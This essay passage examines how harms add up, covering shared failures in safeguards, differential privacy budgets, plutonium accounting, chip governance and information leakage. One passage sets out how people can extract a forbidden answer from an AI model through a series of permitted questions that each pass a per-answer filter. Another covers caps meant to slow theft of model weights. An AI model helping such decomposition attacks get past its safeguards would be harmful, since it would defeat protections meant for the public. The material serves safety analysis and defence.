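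The multiplication assumes that the checks fail independently. If any flaw that gets past code review also gets past the analysis and the tests, the path's probability is 1% × 10%, or one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times higher. The same kind of mistake occurred at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, where the power cables for three supposedly independent systems for pumping cooling water into the core ran through the same trays. In 1975 a worker looking for leaks with a candle set the trays on fire, as the National Academies describe in *The Owner's Role in Project Risk Management* (2005).

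Gooen discusses the problem at length in *Entanglements*. In a hypothetical case, three safeguards that each stop 90% of threats should together stop 99.9%, but shared blind spots reduce that to 95%, so 50 times as many threats get through. A fault tree can include a shared cause like the cable trays, but only if somebody has thought of it.

Euler allocation, a method from finance, divides a total risk among the parts of a system. Let xᵢ be the size of part i and R(x) the risk of the whole. Suppose that scaling every part by the same factor scales the risk by that factor too, so that doubling everything doubles the risk. Mathematicians call this homogeneity of degree 1. If R is also smooth enough to have derivatives, then

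R(x) = x₁·∂R/∂x₁ + x₂·∂R/∂x₂ + … + xₙ·∂R/∂xₙ

Each term is one part's share of the total risk, calculated by multiplying the part's size by the rate at which total risk rises as that part grows. For the bot, total expected damage is a sum, so the shares are the original $5, $50 and $1. The method is more useful for measures like expected shortfall.

Without homogeneity, the shares do not add up to the total. If R = (x₁ + x₂)² and the parts have sizes 3 and 4, the total risk is 49, but the shares are 42 and 56, which add up to 98. Harm that jumps at a threshold has no derivative there. Gooen accepts in *Euler Allocation* that AI safety does not yet have a suitable measure, because existing schemes such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels go up in steps.

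Even with homogeneity, a part's share can be larger than its risk alone. Under the rule R = (√x₁ + √x₂)², two harms of 100 combine to 400, and Euler allocation correctly gives each a share of 200, twice its separate risk. *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (Tasche, 2007) shows that, for smooth, homogeneous measures, every share stays at or below the part's separate risk if and only if the measure is subadditive.

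So Euler allocation can handle harm that is more than the sum of its parts, but someone must first supply R, which is the difficult step. Each part's share also depends on the other parts. If the second part grows from 100 to 400, the first part's share rises from 200 to 300 even though the first part is unchanged. A component with a fixed allowance of 200 would then exceed it because of what another component did.

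Safety margins are the simplest remedy. The bot's budget is almost nine times its estimated harm, which is more than enough to cover the error in the answer-writer's figure. Gooen points out that pharmacologists use factors of 100 to 1,000. A margin works if the true harm exceeds the estimate by no more than the margin's factor. For the two keys, the true expected loss was about 51 times the estimate when the thefts were independent and 5,000 times when they were linked, so even a factor of 1,000 might not be enough.

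*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) uses data to replace some of the guesswork. It keeps a running account of the harm an agent has done and uses past episodes to decide when to stop the agent. This keeps average harm within a chosen limit if new episodes are statistically like the old ones. The limit covers only the kinds of harm the researchers chose to count, and the past episodes may not include rare disasters.

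### The "Bounded Harm" theorem

A post on LessWrong claims to derive a limit on harm from linear logic, without estimating any probabilities. The post has little standing, and it carries a notice that the forum does not accept work written by language models or heavily reliant on them, but its central claim sounds plausible enough to be worth checking. According to its "Bounded Harm" theorem, an agent with finite resources R can do at most |R| of harm, because every harmful action uses up resources and the agent cannot create more.

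The full proof introduces a function f, which increases with r, and takes f(r) as the most harm that an action using r units can do. It then argues that

total harm ≤ f(r₁) + f(r₂) + … + f(rₙ) ≤ f(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) ≤ f(|R|)

Linear logic does not supply f. A limit on the harm from each action is an assumption about the world, and so is the first inequality, which rules out cases like the two keys.

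The second inequality requires f to be superadditive, meaning that f(a) + f(b) ≤ f(a + b). The proof assumes only that f is increasing, which is not enough. Suppose f(r) = √r and an agent takes 100 actions that use one unit each. Each action can do √1 = 1 of harm, so the total can reach 100, but the stated bound is √100 = 10.

If f is superadditive, the second inequality holds, but the proof gives a limit of f(|R|), not the |R| stated in the theorem. With f(r) = r² and 100 units, the proof's limit is 10,000 and the theorem's is 100. The argument does work with the premises about harm per unit and joint harm, which give a limit of k × |R|. Linear logic shows only that the agent uses no more than |R| units.

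## Privacy loss and plutonium: two running totals that limit harm

A running total can limit serious harm if people add up the right thing. Computer scientists add up a quantity called privacy loss to limit what published statistics reveal about any one person. Nuclear inspectors add up kilograms of plutonium to check that nobody has taken enough for a bomb.

### Privacy loss

Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients are over 40. Anyone who knows the age of every patient except John Doe can use the count to work out whether he is over 40. Differential privacy limits this kind of leak by adding random noise to each published figure.

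Reed and Pierce (2010), in *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger*, give the standard definition. Let b and b′ be two databases that differ by one person's record. A randomised query q is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

Pr[q(b) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[q(b′) ∈ S]

One person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. A smaller ε means stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.105. Reed and Pierce imagine a patient who fears that the published result will lead an insurer to refuse cover. If the chance of refusal is 5% without the patient's record, it is at most about 5.5% with it.

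The amount of noise depends on the query's sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the true answer. For a count, it is 1. The hospital draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a curve that falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, and sets its spread to the sensitivity divided by ε. Here the spread is 1/0.1 = 10, so the published count is off by 10 on average. Adding or removing one record shifts the curve by at most 1, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/10), as the definition requires.

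An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of thousands. But if someone asks how many patients are over 40 and named John Doe, the true answer is 0 or 1, and the noise hides it. Asking for "1,000 if John Doe is over 40, otherwise 0" does not help, because the sensitivity is then 1,000 and the noise grows in proportion.

### Why the losses add up

Suppose an analyst sees the hospital's first answer, a₁, and then chooses a second query, which gives the answer a₂. Let the privacy losses be ε₁ and ε₂. Writing P for probabilities under database b and P′ for those under b′,

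P(a₁ and a₂) = P(a₁) × P(a₂ given a₁)

≤ e^ε₁ × P′(a₁) × e^ε₂ × P′(a₂ given a₁)

= e^(ε₁ + ε₂) × P′(a₁ and a₂)

Adding the probabilities of all the pairs of answers in a set gives the same limit for the set. The same argument applies to each further query, so ten queries of 0.1 use up a budget of 1, and the patient's 5% chance of losing cover can rise to at most 5% × e, or 13.6%.

The limit on a₂ holds whatever a₁ was and however the analyst chose the second query. The hospital controls the noise, so it can guarantee this by drawing fresh noise for every answer. Wang's risk budget for AI agents needs the same condition, but it relies on a monitor's estimate of the risk, which can be wrong.

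The sum also holds when an analyst has outside knowledge, because the definition covers every pair of databases. An analyst who already knows every record except John Doe's faces the same limit on what they can learn from the answers. An exact answer has no finite ε, though, so capping the number of exact answers would not give this guarantee.

Only the privacy losses add up in this way. Suppose the insurer refuses cover only if all ten answers point the same way, and the patient's record makes each of them 10.5% more likely. If the noise in each answer is independent, the record makes all ten together 172% more likely, whereas ten increases of 10.5% add up to only 105%. The harm is therefore superadditive. The hospital avoids the problem by adding the exponents first and then calculating the probability. This is the F(B) method that works for the bridge. It limits the total and then calculates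 how much harm that total allows.

### How Fuzz checks the sum

Reed and Pierce built this addition into a programming language called Fuzz. At its core, as *Bunched Fuzz* (2022) explains, Fuzz is a type system for tracking sensitivity. The judgment

`x :₂ db ⊢ e : τ`

means that the program e uses the database x with a sensitivity of 2, so changing one record moves the result by at most 2. If a program uses x with sensitivity r in one half of a pair and s in the other, the checker records r + s for the pair, as with other graded types.

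To handle noisy answers, Reed and Pierce needed a distance between two random results. They took the largest logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities and divided it by ε. With that choice, a function from databases to random results has a sensitivity of 1 exactly when it is ε-differentially private. Sensitivity and privacy loss then obey the same rules, including this one for running two queries in a row:

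```
Δ ⊢ e : #τ        Γ, x :∞ τ ⊢ e′ : #τ′
---------------------------------------
  Δ + Γ ⊢ let #x = e in e′ : #τ′
```

The sign # marks a random result. Δ records how much the first query, e, uses the database, and Γ does the same for the rest of the program, e′. The checker adds them below the line. The ∞ means that e′ can use the first answer, x, any number of times, because working with a published answer causes no further privacy loss.

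A program that runs ten such queries has a type like `!₁₀ db ⊸ #R`. The `!₁₀` lets it use the database ten times, and the `#R` means the result is a random number. If ε is 0.1, the total loss is at most 1, and the checker rejects a program that runs an eleventh query under this type. A program may run fewer, which makes Fuzz closer to an affine system than a strictly linear one.

The types can also show when adding up privacy losses would give too high a total. In a histogram of patients' ages with 12 bars, each patient appears in only one bar, so adding or removing a patient changes only that bar. Publishing the whole histogram with noise therefore adds 0.1 to the total, rather than 1.2 (0.1 for each bar).

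Reed and Pierce also wrote a program to find clusters in a set of points. Each round uses three noisy totals, so two rounds consume 6ε of the privacy budget. On 12,500 artificial points with a total budget of 0.05, the program usually came reasonably close to the true centres of the two clusters.

The running total of privacy loss can still miss a leak. Suppose an analyst asks the hospital to count the records that pass a test, and writes the test so that it runs forever on John Doe's record but finishes on every other. If the query never returns, the analyst learns that John Doe is in the database, and noise in the answer cannot hide that. Reed and Pierce's remedies include a time limit on the test for each record.

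### Where the privacy total is too high, and what it leaves out

Over many queries, the sum can be far higher than necessary. Some answers make it look more likely that John Doe's record is in the database and others make it look less likely, so the losses partly cancel. A result called advanced composition takes this into account. For n queries with a loss of ε each, it limits the total loss to

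ε × √(2n × ln(1/δ)) + n × ε × (e^ε − 1)

In return, the hospital has to accept a slightly weaker guarantee, which adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side of the definition. If δ is one in a million, the formula limits the total loss from 1,000 queries of 0.01 each to about 1.8, instead of 10. For ten queries of 0.1 each, the formula also gives about 1.8, but the plain sum is only 1. Both are valid upper limits, so the hospital can use whichever suits it better.

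Fuzz can check only the plain sum. *Contextual Linear Types for Differential Privacy* (2020) explains that definitions with a δ do not scale linearly, so Fuzz's rules cannot handle them. Later systems, including *Fuzzi* (2019), support them.

The budget also has to cover everyone who publishes statistics from the same records. If an insurer holds copies of the hospital's records and uses its own budget of 1, a patient's total loss is 2, and a 5% risk can rise to 37%. The limit applies to one record at a time. If five members of a family are in the database and each person's loss is 1, their records together can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148.

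Some harm does not depend on any one person's record. Dwork (2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums rise whether or not she took part, and if she did not, her privacy loss is zero. In the example, the finding also helps Mary by prompting her to join a programme to stop smoking. Differential privacy limits the difference that Mary's own record makes, so it cannot limit the total harm from publishing a true fact about smokers.

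### The plutonium account

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear plants to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Much of this work resembles checking the stock in a warehouse. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) gives an equation that amounts to

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

The amount in brackets is how much plutonium should be there according to the plant's records, and the closing stock is the amount the staff measure. Additions include plutonium that a reactor creates, and removals include radioactive decay and measured waste.

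The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, is an example. According to the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC) in Tokyo, part of the plant began 2007 with 737 kg of plutonium, separated another 1,880 kg and shipped none. It ended the year with 2,612 kg, which is 5 kg less than the sum of the first two figures. Decay and waste explain most of the difference, and 1.3 kg was unaccounted for.

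The IAEA uses a "significant quantity" to decide how much missing material matters. This is the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium it is 8 kg, including what a bomb-maker would lose during manufacture. For highly enriched uranium, it is an amount containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235.

A bomb can be made with less material than these figures, as Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, Moore writes, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which makes the choice of number political as well as technical.

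The harm from stolen plutonium has a threshold. A hundred grams is too little for a bomb, but several kilograms may be enough to destroy a city. A running total can still limit this harm, because the harm depends on the total amount stolen and the limit can be set below the threshold.

A running total works for plutonium because the material is scarce, conserved and impossible to copy. Making it takes a reactor, and separating it takes a reprocessing plant. Apart from production and decay, which operators can calculate, the amount stays constant, so removing a kilogram from a store leaves the store a kilogram short. The total also helps limit harm because anyone who wants a bomb needs either plutonium or enriched uranium, which the IAEA also counts.

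People can still try to make one kilogram count twice. The IAEA's glossary gives the example of borrowing material from another plant to fill a gap during an inspection. No type checker can prevent this, so inspectors rely on measures such as seals and cameras. Other ways to hide missing material include false records and dummy fuel.

The account also has to cover enough plants and enough time. If two plants each lose 5 kg in a year, each loss is below the significant quantity, but together they are enough for a bomb. The same is true if one plant loses 5 kg in each of two years. The IAEA therefore evaluates each country as a whole, and it can add up a plant's unaccounted-for material over several years. But material from a secret plant does not appear in any account, and Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports that even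 the IAEA's head of safeguards accepted that its inspectors could not be sure of finding every secret plant.

A plutonium account detects a loss after it happens, whereas Khan's library blocks a call before the money is spent. According to Lyman, a critic of the system at the Union of Concerned Scientists, the IAEA's standard goal is to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within a month. But the IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into bomb components takes only 7 to 10 days. Even a successful check could therefore come too late to prevent a bomb, although the risk of getting caught may still deter a government from trying.

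### A 1% error at a large plant

Nobody can measure plutonium exactly while it is moving through a plant as liquid and powder. Under the IAEA's standard for plutonium reprocessing, the expected error is 1% when a plant balances its plutonium accounts. At a small laboratory, that might be a few grams. Rokkasho's planned output is eight metric tons of plutonium a year, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building irresistible terrorist target, experts say* (2014), and 1% of that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

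The 80 kg is a standard deviation, so an inspector needs a larger discrepancy before concluding that something is missing. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the inspector accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, the alarm has to be set at 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. A real loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations higher, at 263 kg, to trigger it 95% of the time. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this calculation for Rokkasho and, as Lyman reports, got 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. A loss of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%.

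Balancing the material accounts more often helps, because less material passes through between checks. The figures below assume that the 1% error applies only to the material handled in each period.

| Books closed | Plutonium handled | 1% error | Loss that triggers an alarm 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
| Every month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| Every week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

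Weekly checks could therefore detect the sudden loss of 8 kg. But a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment. Operators can instead estimate what is inside the equipment while it runs, which adds further errors.

Weekly checks are also less effective against a slow theft. Someone who takes 160 grams a week has more than 8 kg after a year, and the weekly errors build up as well. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, as privacy losses do in advanced composition, and the total error for the year is about 11 kg. But if the same faulty instrument causes all of them, they add up to 80 kg again.

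Large discrepancies have taken a long time to explain. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had extracted 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than expected. In April it reduced the figure to 59 kg and blamed a computational error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). Lyman reports that the government accounted for the rest by saying that 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed and 12 kg was stuck in the fuel's metal casings. He doubts that anyone could have known these amounts so precisely.

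At the Thorp plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Accounting staff noticed the loss before safety instruments detected it, but only eight months after the leak began. None of this is evidence of theft at either plant, but it shows that a loss many times larger than a significant quantity can stay hidden in the accounts for months.

The limit on harm therefore has to include the accounting error. If the books show that nothing is missing but could be wrong by e kilograms, harm is at most F(e), not F(0). A bridge owner whose scales are off by 1% can allow for the error by keeping loads slightly further below the maximum. At Rokkasho, the error is larger than the threshold, so inspectors cannot rule out a bomb from the accounts alone.

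### Would the same accounting work for AI chips?

Privacy losses and amounts of plutonium both add up to reliable totals, but for different reasons. Privacy losses add up because researchers defined them as logarithms of probability ratios, and the hospital can calculate each one exactly because it chooses the noise. Amounts of plutonium add up regardless of definitions because plutonium is a physical substance, but people have to measure them.

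Several proposals for governing AI also involve counting something physical. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, some of which compare controlling advanced computer chips to controlling uranium or plutonium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests tracking chips from the factory to the data centre because, like enriched uranium, they are hard to make. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that nobody can build an advanced AI model without them.

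Chips are scarce and easy to count, and copying one takes an extremely advanced factory. But they are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect at borders than nuclear material, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* cites reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China. Large data centres are easier to find. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) shows one that draws 960 megawatts from an adjacent nuclear power station, and argues that inspectors could monitor both.

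The comparison is weaker on what counting chips would limit. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that a chip is where the work happens, not a material that goes into it. A bomb uses up its plutonium, but a chip can keep computing for years, so a thousand chips can do twice as much in two years as in one. Counting chips therefore limits how fast someone can compute. Limiting total computation would also require a meter on each chip, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists such meters among the technologies that still need research.

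AI also has no agreed equivalent of the 8 kg threshold for plutonium. AI Frontiers argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability, so a chip limit that is safe this year may be too high next year. The Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* replies that governments also had to negotiate the nuclear thresholds that marked where peaceful use ended. The disagreement between the 8 kg and 4 kg figures supports that reply. But those negotiators could rely on the amount of plutonium in a bomb staying roughly the same.

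*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives a cautiously optimistic assessment of using chips to verify a treaty on the most computation-heavy AI development. It argues that, with enough preparation, most foreseeable difficulties would be ones that nuclear arms control has already overcome. It acknowledges that algorithms and data are harder to track than chips.

The finished model is harder still, because it is a file and can be copied. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, a good enough measurement will show that the store has 8 kg less. Copying a model leaves the original and every chip in place, so an inspector who counted everything in the building afterward would find nothing missing.

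## Information: answers that reveal more together than apart

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inspector has to measure what goes out rather than look for what is missing. Two messages can together reveal everything even if each reveals nothing alone, in which case adding up how much each message reveals gives a total of zero.

### A secret in two halves

Suppose a company wants to hide whether it is about to be sold. It writes the answer as a bit S, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and tosses a coin to get a random bit A. It then calculates B = A ⊕ S, where ⊕ is exclusive-or, which gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. So B equals A if there is no sale and differs from A if there is one.

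An employee who sees only A sees the result of a coin toss. One who sees only B also sees a random bit, because combining S with a random bit gives a random bit. Neither learns anything about the sale alone, but if they share A and B, they know the answer for certain.

Information theorists measure this with mutual information, the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A yes-or-no question with even odds has one bit of uncertainty. Here A reveals 0 bits about S, B reveals 0 bits, and the pair reveals 1 bit, so Premise 2 fails. The safety margins that fixed some of the earlier estimates don't help here, because multiplying zero by any margin still gives zero.

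In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that splits a secret into any number of shares, so that any k of them reveal it and any k − 1 reveal nothing. When k is 2, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the line. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single share is consistent with every possible height.

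The method keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime number, which makes every crossing equally likely. With the prime 11, a secret of 7 and a random slope of 4, the shares at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 4 and 8, the remainders of 11, 15 and 19. Anyone with the first two shares can subtract to find the slope, 4, and step back from 0 to −4, which is the same as 7 in this arithmetic. A single share fits every secret from 0 to 10, each with exactly one slope. Since the slope was random, the share reveals nothing about the secret. For larger k, the line becomes a curve that takes k points to determine.

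A budget can protect such a secret by counting shares instead of what each share reveals. If nobody can collect more than k − 1 shares, nothing leaks. This is the F(B) method again, and it needs a pooled budget because, if k is 5, two people capped at 4 shares each can combine eight. It also requires knowing which items are shares of the same secret, and an AI model's answers aren't labeled that way.

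### A limit on each answer

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, apply this kind of accounting to AI models that refuse dangerous questions. They worry about people who work out the answer to a forbidden question by asking only permitted ones. A filter that checks one answer at a time can pass every answer in such a conversation.

They measure the harm as impermissible information leakage. Let p be the probability that the person gives to the correct, forbidden answer before the conversation, and p′ the probability afterwards. Then

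leakage = p′ × log(p′ / p)

The logarithm measures how many times more confident the person has become, and multiplying by p′ gives more weight to people who end up nearly sure. For example, going from 10% to 90% and going from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold increases, each worth about 3.2 bits before the weighting. After weighting, the first counts as 2.85 bits and the second as 0.03 bits.

A safeguard has to work before anyone knows what the model will reply, so the theory uses the average leakage over all possible replies, added up over all the forbidden answers. Suppose a safeguard keeps this average to at most ε for any single reply. According to the paper's composition theorem, after k replies

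expected leakage ≤ k × ε + D₂ + D₃ + … + Dₖ

Here Dⱼ measures how much information reply j shares with the earlier replies once the secret is known. In the company sale example, ε is zero, but anyone who knows S can calculate B from A, so D₂ is 1 bit, the size of the entire secret. The theorem gives the right limit, but all of it comes from D₂, which no check on single replies would measure.

The extra terms vanish when the replies have nothing in common apart from the secret. Glukhov and colleagues show that this happens when each reply is a fixed function of the secret, or when the replies are independent once the secret is known. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 75% of the time, with independent errors. One reply reveals 0.19 bits of mutual information, and two replies to the same question reveal 0.33 bits, less than twice as much. The information from repeated questions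 is therefore subadditive, and a limit per answer is, if anything, too cautious.

The theorem needs a correction. Its measure counts only forbidden answers, so becoming more certain of a harmless answer does not count as a leak. Suppose "yes" is forbidden, "no" is harmless, and both are equally likely. If the answer is "no", the model gives the same random bit twice. If it is "yes", the model gives two independent random bits. One bit alone reveals nothing, but two different bits prove that the answer is "yes". By the paper's measure, the pair leaks 0.10 bits on average.

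The theorem puts the limit at zero, because it also calculates D₂ only for the forbidden answer, and in that case the two bits are independent. The published proof starts with a sum over forbidden answers and ends with a sum over all answers. But the proof works for ordinary mutual information, which counts every answer throughout. With that measure, the pair reveals 0.31 bits and the limit is 0.5.

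### The cost to honest users

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a simple safeguard that returns the model's reply with probability t and an empty reply otherwise. If the most revealing reply would leak L on average, setting t = ε / L limits the average leak from any one reply to ε. When L is below ε, every reply goes through.

Suppose L is 0.5 bits and the provider will accept a total leak of 1 bit over 100 replies. Then ε is 0.01 bits and t is 2%. The safeguard applies to everyone, so an honest user who asks a similar question gets an empty reply 98% of the time. It also fails to protect the company's secret. Each half leaks nothing by itself, so L is zero and both halves go out in full.

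They prove a more general limit for any safeguard that keeps leakage to ε per reply. An honest user can learn at most ε, plus whatever the answer to the forbidden question would not settle, plus whatever makes a harmless conclusion more likely. A pharmacist checking which medicines are dangerous together needs much the same facts as a poisoner, so strictly limiting what the poisoner can learn also restricts the pharmacist.

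Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, prove a similar result for services that receive a processed version of someone's data instead of the data itself. If the processed version helps with its intended task, it must also help someone infer something else, beyond what the task's result already reveals, and it must help with that inference at least as much as with the task. The theorem assumes that the right result is always somewhat uncertain, as when an app judges emotions from faces. In earlier research they cite, features from a model that classified people by gender also revealed their race.

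### Charging for what came before

A correct sum does exist. The chain rule of information theory gives

I(S; A and B) = I(S; A) + I(S; B given A)

where I stands for mutual information. For the company's secret, this is 0 + 1. Revealing B costs nothing if the listener knows nothing else and 1 bit if the listener already has A. *Observer-Quotient Security* (2026) proves a similar rule for repeated sessions with the same system: losses add up as long as each session's limit holds given everything the earlier sessions disclosed. Differential privacy and Wang's risk budget depend on the same condition.

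Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026) built a working ledger of this kind in *Answer-Only Disclosure*. In their setting, a small language model on the user's device reads a private document, and a larger cloud model, which receives only the question, helps write the answer. In one existing design, the small model drafts a few words at a time and sends them to the cloud for checking. Suppose the user asks whether they can afford a $5,000 transfer. The small model drafts a reply that mentions the user's $12,480 balance, and the cloud model rejects the draft. The final answer leaves the balance out, but the cloud provider has already received it.

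Yuan and colleagues tested this design by hiding a six-digit code in the document. No answer contained the code, but all six digits reached the cloud in 5 of 48 sessions. A meter on the answers would have recorded no leak, so premise 3 fails before the readings are added.

Their own design sends the cloud only the question and the answer so far, so metering the answer is enough. For each new word or part of a word, the ledger charges for how far the private document shifted the probabilities, given the preceding text. When the budget runs out, the document stops influencing the answer. The charges add up within and across answers. A random six-digit code contains about 20 bits, so four answers with a budget of 5.8 bits each could reveal all of it.

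Here too, protecting privacy reduces usefulness. On school math problems with the numbers hidden from the cloud model, the ledger design with an unlimited budget raised a very small model's accuracy from 41% to 83%. On average, the ledger charged between 75 and 104 bits per answer. With a budget of 23 bits or less, accuracy stayed close to what the cloud model could achieve without the numbers.

A budget in bits can also be less strict than it sounds. With a budget of 5.8 bits for a 20-bit code, the paper's guarantee still allows the cloud a 34% chance of guessing the code. The budget limits the average amount of information revealed, so a system can meet it by revealing the whole code about a third of the time and nothing otherwise.

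Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, propose a stricter measure called maximal leakage. A leak of n bits by this measure makes a correct guess at most 2ⁿ times as likely, whatever secret the attacker is after. A limit of 5.8 bits would keep the chance of guessing the six-digit code to about 55 in a million. They show the difference with an example from earlier work. For a random 128-bit encryption key, it compares two leaks:

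| What leaks | Mutual information | Chance of guessing the key |
|---|---|---|
| The whole key if it is divisible by 8, otherwise nothing more | 16.2 bits | At least 1 in 8 |
| Always the first 17 bits of the key | 17 bits | 1 in 2¹¹¹ |

By mutual information the two leaks are almost equally bad, but only one of them gives the attacker a realistic chance.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, consider a chain of N agents that each hold a secret and send their output to the next. They prove that if each output reveals at most ε about its own agent's secret, the final output reveals at most (2ᴺ − 1) × ε about all the secrets together. For ten agents, that limit is 1,023 times the limit for one.

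This is far too high. If the secrets are independent and the agents' other inputs are fixed, no agent can pass on more about earlier secrets than it received. Each agent then adds at most ε, so ten agents leak at most ten times the limit for one. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report that leakage grew with the length of the chain in their experiments, but it would also grow with length if the agents' leaks simply added up.

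The theorem's assumptions also exclude a case in which the total could exceed both limits. Suppose two agents share a random bit. The first agent combines the bit with its secret by exclusive-or, and the second agent removes the bit. Neither output reveals anything about its own agent's secret, but the second output is the first agent's secret in full. Agents that work from the same files could easily share randomness.

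### Putting names to anonymous posts

People who post online under a pseudonym often reveal themselves a little at a time. Suppose a forum has 89,000 users, and each post by one of them reveals a fact true of one user in 32, which is 5 bits of information. If these facts are independent, one post leaves about 2,800 candidates, two leave 87 and three leave about 3. The chance of picking the right person rises from 0.04% to 1.2% and then to 37%. Each post adds 5 bits but multiplies the chance of a correct guess by 32, so the right order, as with privacy losses, is to add the bits and then calculate the harm.

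*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI can do this. In one test, the researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films and split each user's posts into two profiles, one from the main film forum and one from smaller ones. Language models then tried to match the profiles using only opinions about films. The models could decline to guess, and the researchers set the confidence required for a guess so that 90% or 99% of guesses were right.

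| Films in both profiles | People | Matched, with 90% of guesses right | Matched, with 99% of guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

An opinion about one film rarely identifies the person who shares it, but opinions about ten or more films identify almost half of the people who share that many. The risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of films, so these figures don't prove that it is superadditive. The figures also come from different groups of people, and those who discuss many films may have more unusual tastes.

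In another test, researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They had removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. With 99% of guesses right, the AI method found 45.1% of the people, while an older statistical method found 0.1%. In a separate experiment, an AI agent that could search the web cost $1 to $4 per profile.

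These rates are probably too high for people who are trying to hide. To have known answers to check against, the researchers used people who had publicly linked their accounts, or split one person's posts into two profiles. Lermen and colleagues accept that both groups may be easier to match than real pseudonymous users. Every profile in these two tests also had a match. The researchers also estimated that if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, the method would still find about 9% of the matches, with 90% of its guesses correct.

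By December 2026, AI models could sometimes identify an author from a single text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, named the account behind 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year. The figure was 13% for users with 1 to 50 posts and 2% for those with none. The model also named the writers of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference, although neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public.

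The aggregation probably happened during training, when the model learned from the authors' other writing. A cap on someone's future posts would not cover any of that writing. Deleting old posts does not remove them from existing models, and rewriting a comment with AI helps only partly. In a test with Claude Opus 5.5, rewriting lowered the share of Reddit comments the model could attribute to their authors from 16.8% to 10.4%.

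Most people in the study were still hard to identify. Fable 5.2 named 26% of the 860 Reddit users at least once, and its accuracy ranged from 79% in a C++ forum to 13% in an anthropology forum. Models almost never identified writers they had no prior information about.

### Counting bytes

Capping the total number of bits sent does limit what leaks. A message of n bits has at most 2ⁿ possible versions, so nobody can learn more than n bits from it about any subject. The company's secret is consistent with this limit, since its two halves take two bits to send and together reveal one bit. The limit holds however the sender combines or encrypts the information. If doing harm takes a very large amount of information, the cap can limit the harm as well.

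The weights of an AI model, the numbers it learns in training, are a good example. Suppose they fill 1 terabyte, which is 1,000 gigabytes, and the company lets 10 gigabytes a day leave its secure computers. A thief would then need at least 100 days to copy the weights out. The cap still allows a good deal of work, since 10 gigabytes holds about 2 billion short words of text. But if customers needed a terabyte a day, the company would have to allow enough traffic for all the weights to leave in a day.

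The same cap of 10 gigabytes a day does not protect a 128-bit encryption key. The key takes up only 16 bytes, so one day's allowance could hold 625 million such keys. Even a cap of 100 bits, which is too low for any useful system, would not protect the key, because a computer can quickly try all 268 million possibilities for the remaining 28 bits.

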